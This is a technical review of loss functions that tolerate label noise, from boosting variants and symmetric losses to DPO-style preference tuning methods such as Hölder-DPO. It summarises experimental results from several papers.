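RealBoost is a version of AdaBoost whose weak classifiers output real-valued scores instead of binary votes. At 40% contamination, SavageBoost had the lowest error on six of the ten datasets and LogitBoost on three. On clean data, SavageBoost needed about 25 rounds, while LogitBoost used all 50.

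The experiment shows that the published SavageBoost algorithm did well, but it is weak evidence that the bounded loss was responsible. The published algorithm multiplies the weight of an example by e^(yG), where y is the label and G is the score from the new rule. Examples that the rule gets right therefore gain weight, which is the reverse of normal boosting. The minimisation described in the paper gives e^(−yG) instead, and with that sign SavageBoost is identical to RealBoost. They are identical because the Savage and exponential losses, in the original scaling, have the same best score for every label probability, and a method that moves directly to its estimate of that score does not use the rest of the loss curve.

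### BrownBoost and RobustBoost under random flips

Freund first tested RobustBoost on the 21-feature data that Long and Servedio had designed to make convex boosters fail. In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features agree with the label, so flipping the label produces a large negative margin. In half the examples, only 11 features agree with the label. With 10% of labels flipped, training error measured against the correct labels was 24.3% for AdaBoost and 22.6% for LogitBoost. For RobustBoost, it was 5.5% with θ = 0 and 0.9% with θ = 0.2.

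The margins showed that LogitBoost got about half of the close cases wrong because each flipped easy example had a weight near 1, while each close case had a much smaller weight. After 100 rounds, RobustBoost gave the easy examples almost no weight, whether their labels were right or wrong, and could then learn the close cases.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, extended this to higher flip rates and included BrownBoost. They trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the test errors against the correct labels:

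| Flip rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

The advantage depends heavily on how many features agree with the label in the close cases. When 13 agreed instead of 11, LogitBoost made almost no errors at a flip rate of 10%. At a flip rate of 30%, its error was 11%, against 4% for BrownBoost and 3% for RobustBoost.

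On real data the differences were much smaller. Cheamanunkul and colleagues used two image datasets and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On Satimage, a set of satellite images, with 20% of labels flipped and about 1,100 training examples, the areas were 0.942 for LogitBoost, 0.946 for AdaBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With four times as much data, the areas ranged from 0.968 to 0.975. On a dataset of faces, every method scored above 0.998 even with flipped labels. The paper reports that both non-convex methods were significantly better than LogitBoost in all settings, but in its results for clean Satimage data with the full training set, LogitBoost scored higher than both, at 0.983 against 0.977 and 0.976.

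McDonald and colleagues, who did not invent these algorithms, found even less of an advantage over LogitBoost. They corrupted 20% of the labels in four real datasets. BrownBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost on all four. Its error was slightly lower than LogitBoost's on two datasets and higher on the other two, by up to 3.3 points, even though they had used the true noise rate to set BrownBoost's time budget. LogitBoost ran in different software with a different base learner, so small differences between the two mean little.

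### Setting the target error

BrownBoost and RobustBoost need a target error ε that matches the share of wrong labels. Cheamanunkul and colleagues recommend setting it slightly above the flip rate, and show what happens when it is slightly below. These are their training errors against the correct labels on synthetic data:

| Flip rate | BrownBoost, ε 2 points too low | BrownBoost, ε 2 points above | RobustBoost, ε 2 points too low | RobustBoost, ε 2 points above |
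|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 14% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

When the target is too low, no vote can reach it, so the clock almost stops. In these runs it got no further than 27% of the way, so the algorithm never reached the stage where it stops fitting the mislabelled examples. A target that is far too high also produces a poor classifier, because the algorithm stops after a few rounds.

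The flip rate is rarely known, so practitioners usually choose ε by cross-validation over a grid of values, which is slow because each value needs a full run. Cheamanunkul and colleagues instead start at ε = 0 and raise it slightly whenever the clock stalls, without restarting. They used this method in their comparisons with AdaBoost and LogitBoost, so those results did not depend on knowing the flip rate.

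The margin target θ is a second setting, which Freund chooses by cross-validation. Li and Bradic object that both algorithms are sensitive to small changes in their settings, and that nobody had established their statistical or convergence properties. They prefer a loss that stays fixed, such as the Savage loss. A fixed loss needs no estimate of the flip rate, but it starts reducing the weight of a contradicted example in the first round, before the vote has had enough rounds to fit it.

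A recent benchmark shows how the methods perform without tuning. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, ran nine boosters at their default settings on eight datasets of roughly 500 to 1,100 examples. Besides random flips, they tested adversarial ones, reversing the labels of the examples that a LogitBoost model trained on clean data had classified with the largest margins. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, for five of the nine:

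| Method | 10% random | 20% random | 10% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost | 3.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| RobustBoost | 3.1 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| BrownBoost | 2.7 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| XGBoost, squared loss | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 |

At default settings, RobustBoost was hardly more robust than LogitBoost, and BrownBoost was only somewhat more robust. Both also ranked below AdaBoost and LogitBoost on clean labels. XGBoost, a widely used tree booster, had the smallest rise when run with the squared loss, which is convex and gives an example at a margin of −5 six times the weight of one at a margin of 0. But XGBoost ranked worst of the five on clean labels, and it uses its own trees and default settings, so its small rise is weak evidence that the squared loss itself is robust to wrong labels.

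## Symmetric losses: sigmoid, ramp and unhinged

BrownBoost and RobustBoost need an estimate of the flip rate, and the Savage loss carries no guarantee against random flips. Symmetric losses do carry one, and nobody has to know the flip rate to use it. A loss is symmetric if, for some constant K and every margin z,

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K.

The loss on a label and the loss on the reversed label then add up to the same amount, whatever the model's score. (Symmetric noise is a different idea: it describes the labels, not the loss.)

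### The proof

Let R be a model's average loss over all comparisons when the labels are correct, and R′ its average loss after every label has flipped with probability ε. A flip changes the sign of the margin, so

R′ = (1 − ε) · average of ℓ(z) + ε · average of ℓ(−z)

= (1 − ε)R + ε(K − R)

= (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

The term εK is the same for every model, and 1 − 2ε is positive as long as ε is below one half. A model with a lower loss than another on clean labels therefore also has a lower loss on noisy labels, so the same model minimises both losses. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) gave this proof in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it also applies to the linear models in Long and Servedio's theorem.

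The count of errors is symmetric, with K = 1, because reversing a label turns a right answer into a wrong one and vice versa. Manwani and Sastry (2011) had already proved the result for this case in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*. The later paper extended it to losses with a slope that is useful for training.

The four comparisons from Long and Servedio's example show the proof at work, with the same two sets of weights as candidate models. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with K = 1. These are the summed losses at g = 0.01:

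| Loss | Labels | (100, 0), no errors | (2.32, 18.8), two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | clean | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Logistic | 10% flips | 11.24 | 2.27 |
| Sigmoid | clean | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Sigmoid | 10% flips | 1.05 | 1.56 |

The sigmoid rows follow the formula. With four comparisons the constant is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so 0.81 becomes 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.4 = 1.05. Flips narrow the gap between the models from 0.64 to 0.51 but leave the better model ahead, whereas under the logistic loss they reverse the order.

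For a loss that isn't symmetric, the same algebra gives

R′ = (1 − 2ε)R + ε · average of [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)].

Under the logistic loss, the sum in brackets is 1.39 at a margin of zero and about 100 at a margin of 100 or −100. Flipped labels therefore act as a penalty on confident scores, whether right or wrong, and this penalty is why the first model ranks lower.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. For the logistic loss with two classes, the symmetric part is −z/2. Flipping labels with probability ε multiplies that part by 1 − 2ε on average and leaves the other part unchanged.

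### Sigmoid and ramp

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Slope | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | −e^z/(1 + e^z)² | 1 |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | −1/2 between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | −1 everywhere | 2 |

The sigmoid loss is a smoothed count of errors. It equals 1 − σ(z), the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the opposite label. Its slope is −0.25 at a margin of zero and less than 0.007 in magnitude at margins of 5 and −5. Ghosh and colleagues multiply the margin by a steepness factor, and a larger factor brings the loss closer to the plain count. In preference tuning, β already has this effect.

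The ramp loss is older than the theory of symmetric losses, and one of its early uses was to make training faster. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on squared weights. Its solution is a weighted sum of training examples, the support vectors, and every training example it misclassifies becomes one of them. Noisy data therefore make it slow. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, made the hinge loss flat below a chosen margin s:

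max(0, 1 − z) − max(0, s − z).

Examples with margins below s then no longer affect the solution, so they stop being support vectors. On images of digits with 10% label noise, the number of support vectors fell from 3,317 to 601, and on census data it fell from 11,347 to 4,588. Accuracy hardly changed, and the test error on the digits was 0.5% with either loss, so training with the convex hinge loss had worked equally well despite the wrong labels. Both SVMs used a flexible kernel, which allows curved boundaries, and random label flips harm flexible models least.

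Because the loss is a difference of two convex functions, Collobert and colleagues could train with it by solving a series of convex problems. The first round is an ordinary SVM. Each later round replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the previous solution, which cancels the influence of examples whose margins were below s in that solution. The loss never rises from one round to the next, and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, though not always at the lowest possible loss.

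This clipped hinge is symmetric only at s = −1, where it is twice the ramp loss in the table. At s = 0, for example, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 2 at z = 0 but 1 at z = 1. Since Collobert and colleagues chose s by validation, the symmetry guarantee doesn't cover all of their results.

Ghosh and colleagues did test robustness. In one artificial two-dimensional problem with unevenly spread classes, 10% flips cut the accuracy of a linear SVM to 77.8%, while the sigmoid and ramp losses stayed at 96% or above even with 40% flips. On real data the advantage was smaller. These are accuracies on clean test labels, in per cent, for linear classifiers on two medium-sized datasets:

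| Dataset and flip rate | Ramp | Sigmoid | SVM | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, 0% | 84.7 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Ionosphere, 20% | 81.2 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| Ionosphere, 40% | 75.1 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Breast cancer, 0% | 97.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer, 20% | 97.1 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Breast cancer, 40% | 93.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 | 88.1 |

With up to 20% of labels flipped, the choice of loss made little difference. At 40%, the symmetric losses were more accurate by about four to six points, but results varied by four to seven points between random splits of the data. The symmetric losses also lost up to ten points of accuracy, although under the theorem they should have lost none. Manwani and Sastry proved that the squared loss also tolerates uniform flips, yet its accuracy fell as much as the SVM's here. The theorems assume unlimited data, while the ionosphere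 dataset has only 351 examples.

### The only convex symmetric loss

A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) for some constant K. If ℓ is convex, then ℓ(−z) is also convex, so K − ℓ(−z) is concave. ℓ is therefore both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line. A sloping line eventually goes below zero, so a convex symmetric loss that never goes negative must be constant.

Van Rooyen and colleagues used this argument to single out the unhinged loss, 1 − z, which is the hinge loss without its flat part. They also showed that the loss must be symmetric if label flips are to leave the ranking of all models unchanged, including models that draw their scores at random. Symmetry may not be necessary if only the best model has to stay the same. For example, the squared loss meets this weaker requirement with linear models.

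The unhinged loss is as large as the hinge loss when the model contradicts a label, reaching 101 at a margin of −100. But it also rewards confidence when the model agrees with the label, falling to −99 at a margin of +100. With nine correct labels for every wrong one, the average is 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 101 = −79, so a large margin still lowers the average loss despite the flipped labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain that sigmoid and ramp losses achieve robustness by reducing the influence of examples the model gets wrong, while the unhinged loss does so by raising the influence of those it gets right.

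The unhinged loss has no lower bound. If a label favours the first response with probability p, the expected loss at margin z is 1 − (2p − 1)z. When p is above one half, this keeps falling as z grows, so no model minimises it. Applied to DPO's margin, the loss would fall without limit as the policy drove the probability of rejected responses towards zero. Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore cap the scores or, in a linear model, the length of the weight vector.

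In a linear model, the cap affects only the scale of the scores. The best weights are proportional to the average of the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's features. Flipping labels at a rate ε below one half multiplies this average by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't change its direction. Since the unhinged loss ranks the four comparisons correctly with clean labels, it also does so at any of these flip rates.

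### Robust but inaccurate

An average can point the wrong way even when every label is right. In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio proved this with another small dataset, in which half the examples are copies of one point. It again has a parameter g, and the result holds for any g between 0 and about 0.09. With g = 0.05, and with the features again read as differences in accuracy and length, the best unhinged weights point in the direction (1.15, 0.80):

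| Copies | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

A reward based on accuracy alone ranks all four correctly. The unhinged solution gets both copies in the last row wrong, even though no labels are flipped. One comparison with a much longer winner outweighs two with a slightly shorter winner, because raising an already large margin lowers the loss as much as raising a negative margin by the same amount. If both weight vectors have length 1, the total margin is 1.40 for the unhinged solution and 1.15 for the reward based on accuracy alone.

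So the guarantee holds here but is unhelpful, because the error is 50% with or without label flips. A model trained with the logistic loss would classify the clean version perfectly. Long and Servedio add that a booster using the unhinged loss could keep choosing the same simple rule every round, because its example weights never change.

Natural data are usually easier, and Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has done reasonably well on them. On two of the four benchmark datasets in van Rooyen and colleagues' main results, iris and housing, it matched the hinge loss on clean labels and beat it at high flip rates. On another, its error with clean labels was 19%, 14 points higher than the hinge loss's. With 20% of labels flipped, its error was still 19%, while the hinge loss's rose from 5% to 21%.

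### Symmetry and boundedness

The sigmoid and ramp losses are bounded as well as symmetric, so their good results could come from either property. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, separated the two by including the Savage loss, which is only bounded, and the unhinged loss, which is only symmetric. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 examples. In the hardest setting, 35% of the examples labelled positive were really negative, and 45% of those labelled negative were really positive. These are average accuracies over 20 runs, in per cent, with both classes counting equally:

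| Dataset | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Savage | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 80.9 | 84.1 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Waveform | 85.4 | 87.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Twonorm | 95.4 | 96.7 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Mushroom | 94.4 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 84.5 |

Both symmetric losses beat the others on every dataset, while the Savage loss did no better than the convex losses. On clean labels, the losses did not differ significantly. These results are better evidence for symmetry than those of the earlier experiments, but the corruption was extreme, equivalent to a flip rate of 40%.

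The Savage loss's robustness depends on the flip rate ε because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is not constant but varies between 0.5 and 1. Flips can therefore reverse the order of two models only if their average clean losses differ by less than 0.5ε/(1 − 2ε). This threshold is 0.06 at a flip rate of 10%. At 40% it is 1, the loss's whole range, so it no longer rules out any reversal. On Long and Servedio's four comparisons at g = 0.01, the Savage loss accordingly picks a correct linear model at 10% and a model with two errors at 40%. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) similarly describes exact symmetry as overly strict and instead limits how far the sum may vary.

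The unhinged loss did not keep its advantage in larger networks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained with it often classified images poorly, and they suspect the cause is that the loss has no lower bound. They propose a convex loss that is linear, and therefore symmetric, for margins within a chosen range and rises steeply outside it. The steep rise keeps the scores in the range where symmetry holds.

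### Order without probabilities

Consider a single comparison whose label favours response A with probability p. The expected symmetric loss at margin z is

pℓ(z) + (1 − p)(K − ℓ(z)) = (2p − 1)ℓ(z) + (1 − p)K.

If p is above one half, the best margin is whichever one makes ℓ(z) smallest, and p has no further influence on it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove this for all calibrated symmetric losses. Compare the best margins for a narrow and an overwhelming majority:

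| Loss | p = 51% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.04 | 4.6 |
| Sigmoid | infinite | infinite |
| Ramp | any value from 1 up | any value from 1 up |
| Unhinged, scores capped at B | B | B |

Symmetric losses are therefore calibrated but not proper: they identify which response is preferred, but not how strongly. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the preference probability estimated with the logistic loss, but a symmetric loss provides no such estimate. A comparison on which annotators split evenly also provides no training signal on average under a symmetric loss, because at p = 50% the expected loss is K/2 at every margin. The logistic loss would pull that margin towards zero.

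Training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, and stronger majorities produce larger gradients, in proportion to 2p − 1. But the margins then depend on how long training lasted as well as on the preferences. This matters in RLHF, where the size of a reward difference determines how far the policy moves from the reference. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward only needs to rank responses correctly for the policy to improve on the reference, a weaker goal than finding the best policy.

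The sigmoid loss has a guarantee that covers only which response a model picks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a bound under which a model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most twice its excess loss, the amount by which its average sigmoid loss exceeds the minimum. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the excess loss by 1 − 2ε, so when a developer measures it on noisy labels, the factor of 2 becomes 2/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at a flip rate of 30%.

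### What the proof assumes

The proof needs every label to flip with the same probability, below one half. If the flip rate varies between comparisons, the factor 1 − 2ε stays inside the average and weights each comparison. A comparison with a 5% flip rate has a weight of 0.9, and one with a 40% flip rate has a weight of 0.2. If some model has zero loss on clean labels, it remains the best under any positive weights. Ghosh and colleagues extend the result to steep enough sigmoid and ramp losses when some model makes no mistakes on clean labels. Otherwise the weights can change which model minimizes the noisy loss, but that model's clean loss is at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times the lowest achievable, where ε is now the highest flip rate. If the highest flip rate is 40%, the limit is five times the lowest loss. An attacker who reverses a label with certainty gives that comparison a weight of −1, and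 the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem is also about the global minimiser, the model with the lowest loss. Sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a worse model. Ghosh and colleagues ran it from three starting points and kept the best result. On average, label flips don't make this problem worse, because R′ is a rescaled and shifted R. Its local minima are in the same places, and its gradient points in the same direction but is 1 − 2ε times as large. There may also be no minimiser. In the four-comparison example, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the weights grow from (100, 0) to (1000, 0) and beyond. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) avoids such cases by assuming a unique minimiser for clean labels and one for noisy labels.

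For preference tuning, the most demanding assumption is that R and R′ are averages over the whole population of comparisons and over every way the labels could have flipped. A real dataset has only one set of flips. Suppose it has 1,000 comparisons with one label each, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A model that confidently reproduces all 1,000 labels has a total sigmoid loss near 0, while a model that is confidently right about every comparison has a loss near 100. The model that memorised the errors is therefore the global minimiser of the training loss. Ghosh and colleagues say that their theorem applies only to the population average, and they offer a plausibility argument for finite data when there are many examples and the model is not too complex.

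The number of examples needed depends on the flip rate ε. Flips multiply the average difference in loss between two models by 1 − 2ε, but they don't reduce its random variation from one comparison to the next. At a flip rate of 40%, a fifth of the difference remains, and telling the two models apart takes about 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

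## How strongly one wrong comparison pulls on the model

The guarantee for symmetric losses concerns averages over a population of flipped labels. Robust statistics also covers how far a single wrong observation can move the fitted result. How far one wrong comparison moves a trained model depends largely on the slope of the loss at that comparison's margin.

### The influence function

The measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and median of 10. Adding a sixth measurement of 20 raises the mean to 11.7 and the median to 10.5. If the sixth measurement is 200 instead, the mean rises to 41.7, but the median is still 10.5. An estimator that gives no weight to values far from the rest would stay at 10 in both cases.

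The statistician Frank Hampel formalised this comparison in the late 1960s as the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate changes as a small share of unusual observations enters the data. The mean's influence function grows without limit as those observations become more extreme, while the median's levels off. An estimator is called redescending if its influence function eventually returns to zero.

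The same idea works for trained models. If a small share ε of wrong comparisons enters a clean dataset, the weights at the minimum of the loss move by about

−ε · H⁻¹ · (average gradient of the loss on the wrong comparisons),

where H is the curvature of the clean loss at its minimum. The gradient for one comparison is ℓ′(z) times the gradient of the margin. The size of ℓ′(z), which boosting algorithms use as an example weight, is the comparison's pull.

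A model with a single weight w shows how pull and curvature interact. Suppose the two responses in every clean comparison differ by 1 on the only feature, and 90% of labels favour the response with more of it. The logistic and Savage losses are both proper, so both give w = log 9 ≈ 2.2. If wrong comparisons then make up 1% of the data, the formula gives these changes in w:

| Feature difference in the wrong comparisons | Margin | Change, logistic | Change, Savage |
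|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −6.6 | −0.33 | −0.005 |

In the first row, the Savage loss has less than a fifth of the logistic loss's pull, but its curvature is smaller by the same factor, so the weight moves just as far. A small pull therefore doesn't protect the model by itself. In the second row, the Savage loss's pull has almost vanished, while the curvature, which comes from the clean data, has not changed.

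### Pulls at negative margins

These are the absolute slopes of six losses as the model contradicts a label more strongly:

| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin −1 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0066 |
| Ramp | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 (kink) | 0 |
| Savage | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.013 |

A loss is redescending if a comparison's pull on the model tends to zero as the margin becomes more negative. The sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses have this property. A convex loss that slopes downwards at a margin of zero cannot have it.

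A bounded loss that falls smoothly as the margin rises will normally redescend, because a pull that stayed above some fixed size would eventually push the loss past its bound. Some unbounded losses also redescend. For example, log(1 + log(1 + e^(−z))) grows without limit as the margin z falls, but so slowly that its pull fades to zero.

Redescending losses differ in how hard a wrong label pulls relative to correct labels on the same comparison. If the wrong label has a margin of −5, a correct label on that comparison has a margin of +5. Under the sigmoid loss, both pull equally hard, so nine correct labels outweigh one wrong label nine to one. Under the logistic loss, the wrong label pulls 148 times as hard as a correct one. The ratio is also 148 under the Savage loss, because a proper loss needs that ratio to recover the label probability. However, both labels pull weakly under the Savage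 loss compared with labels on comparisons with margins nearer zero, which protects what the model learns from those comparisons.

The scale factor β determines how easily a comparison reaches the flat part of the loss. At β = 0.1, a margin of −5 means the policy's log-ratio for the rejected response exceeds the one for the preferred response by 50. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so wrong and correct labels pull equally hard under any of these losses.

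### Which preference-tuning losses redescend

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) applied influence functions to preference tuning. In their contamination model, a comparison comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of flipped comparisons with probability ε, where ε is below one half. They call a method robust if the influence of a flipped comparison tends to zero as its margin tends to minus infinity.

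Their proof starts from the fact that the average gradient is zero at the minimum of the loss on contaminated data. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the influence formula above. They assume that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded, so the outcome depends on the limit of the pull:

| Method | Limit of the pull | Value at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
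| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | infinite | infinite |
| cDPO, which smooths the labels | 1 − c | 0.9 |
| rDPO, which corrects the loss for flips | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) | 1.125 |

Here c is the flip rate the developer assumes. None of the limits is zero, so none of these methods redescends. The same result follows from the convexity of all four losses.

Fujisawa and colleagues reach the same verdict on Dr. DPO, a method that reweights comparisons, but the original definition of that method contradicts them. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, multiply the DPO pull of each comparison by

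σ(z)^(1/β′) / (average of σ(z)^(1/β′) over the dataset),

where β′ is a setting with a default of 1. As a comparison's margin falls, the numerator tends to zero while the rest of the dataset keeps the denominator positive, so the pull vanishes. The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues instead averages the denominator over flipped comparisons only. With a single flipped comparison, the numerator and denominator are then equal, so the weight is always 1.

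Over a full dataset, Dr. DPO at its default setting has the same minimisers as the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO minimises −log of the average σ(z), and the sigmoid loss is the average of 1 − σ(z), so both are lowest where the average σ(z) is highest.

Fujisawa and colleagues present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss that provably redescends. Their influence analysis of preference tuning was new, but redescending losses had been used before. Tang and colleagues had trained language models with the Savage loss, and ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, included the sigmoid loss. ROPO's full loss does not redescend, because it also includes some of DPO's logistic loss. At ROPO's default setting, a wrong comparison's pull levels off at about a quarter of its maximum.

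### The Hölder-DPO loss

DPO can be seen as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the observed labels to the model's predictions. This divergence uses the logarithm of the probability p = σ(z) that the model gives to a label, so a label that the model considers nearly impossible is very costly. Hölder-DPO uses the density power divergence, which replaces the logarithm with a power of p. The loss on one comparison is

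ℓ = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive setting with a default of 2. This loss always lies between −1 and 0. Its pull is γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)², which vanishes as p tends to zero.

At γ = 1 the Hölder-DPO loss is −2p + p² = (1 − p)² − 1, which is the Savage loss minus one. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect training, so this setting is equivalent to applying the Savage loss to DPO's margin.

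At the default γ = 2, the loss is −3p² + 2p³, and its values at z and −z always sum to −1. This makes the loss symmetric, so the previous section's guarantee against random flips applies. Fujisawa and colleagues don't mention this, but it may partly explain Hölder-DPO's success in their experiments with randomly flipped labels.

Like other symmetric losses, the default loss is not proper, so the model's probability for the majority answer tends to 1 whatever the size of the majority. Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless interpret the trained model's σ(z) as an estimate of the clean label distribution. The discrepancy arises because they approximate the term γp^(1+γ), which should be a sum over all possible outcomes, by computing it only for the observed labels. Adding the same term for the reversed label of each comparison would make the loss proper, and at both γ = 1 and γ = 2 the result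 would be a rescaled Savage loss.

A comparison pulls on the model most strongly when its margin is log(γ/2). This is −0.69 for γ = 1, zero for γ = 2 and 1.1 for γ = 6, so a high γ emphasises comparisons that the model already ranks correctly.

### Estimating the flip rate

Hölder-DPO also provides an estimate of the flip rate that needs no clean data. If flipped comparisons contribute almost nothing to the loss, training fits the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a free scale ξ and solve for the best value, which should be close to 1 − ε. In practice they use

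ξ = (average p) × (sum of p^γ) / (sum of p^(1+γ)),

and estimate the flip rate as 1 − ξ. They added the first factor because the ratio of the two sums is never below 1, which would make every estimate zero or negative. To find the mislabelled comparisons, they sort the labels by p and flag the least probable ones, up to the estimated number.

The method relies on the tail assumption, which requires the average of p^γ over flipped labels to be close to zero under the correct model. This holds if the flipped comparisons have large true margins. For γ = 2, a reversed label with a true margin of 5 has a probability p of 0.0067, so p² is negligible, but with a true margin of 0.5, p is 0.38 and p² is 0.14.

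The estimate is exact if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label 0. An untrained model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is zero whatever the true flip rate.

Honest disagreement between annotators can also look like mislabelling. Suppose nobody flips any labels, 80% of annotators prefer the better response in every comparison, and the model has learned this probability exactly. At γ = 2 the formula estimates a flip rate of 14%. If the model has instead become certain of the majority answer, as the default loss encourages, the estimate rises to 20%.

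### Experiments with random flips

Fujisawa and colleagues first trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They flipped 10 to 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the flip rate rose.

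The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and too low above that. The results at 40% flips depended on γ. In this table, the last column follows from the estimate and the precision, which is the share of flagged labels that were really wrong:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Share of wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Savage) | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
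| 2 (default) | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default setting, the method missed almost half of the wrong labels. Choosing γ = 6 would have fixed this, but a developer who doesn't know the flip rate can't tell which setting gives the right estimate. The Savage loss gave the lowest reward of the five settings. This fits the earlier finding that its protection against random flips weakens at high flip rates, and suggests that a vanishing pull is not enough to make a loss robust to wrong labels.

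The second test used Golden HH, an edited version of Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with up to 40% of labels flipped. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with both base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. With Phi-2, it was the only method to beat the dataset's preferred responses more than half the time, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. It also estimated the flip rates and detected mislabelled pairs nearly perfectly. But the tail assumption is unusually easy to satisfy in this dataset because GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, so a model may be able to recognise a reversed label from writing style alone.

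A third test used larger models and OASST1, a dataset of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of labels flipped. These are the win rates:

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO beat DPO by about five points with both models. Dr. DPO came second both times, as one might expect if it also redescends. Fujisawa and colleagues give no error bars, so Hölder-DPO's lead of two to three points over Dr. DPO is less certain than its lead over DPO.

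### Cleaning a real dataset

Fujisawa and colleagues also ran Hölder-DPO on the original Anthropic HH data, without adding any flips, and estimated that about 25% of the comparisons were mislabelled. This matches some earlier estimates, but it could be too low, since the same default setting gave 24% in the IMDb experiment when the true rate was 40%. It could also be too high, because the formula counts honest minority votes as errors, and Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that these may be common in helpfulness dialogues.

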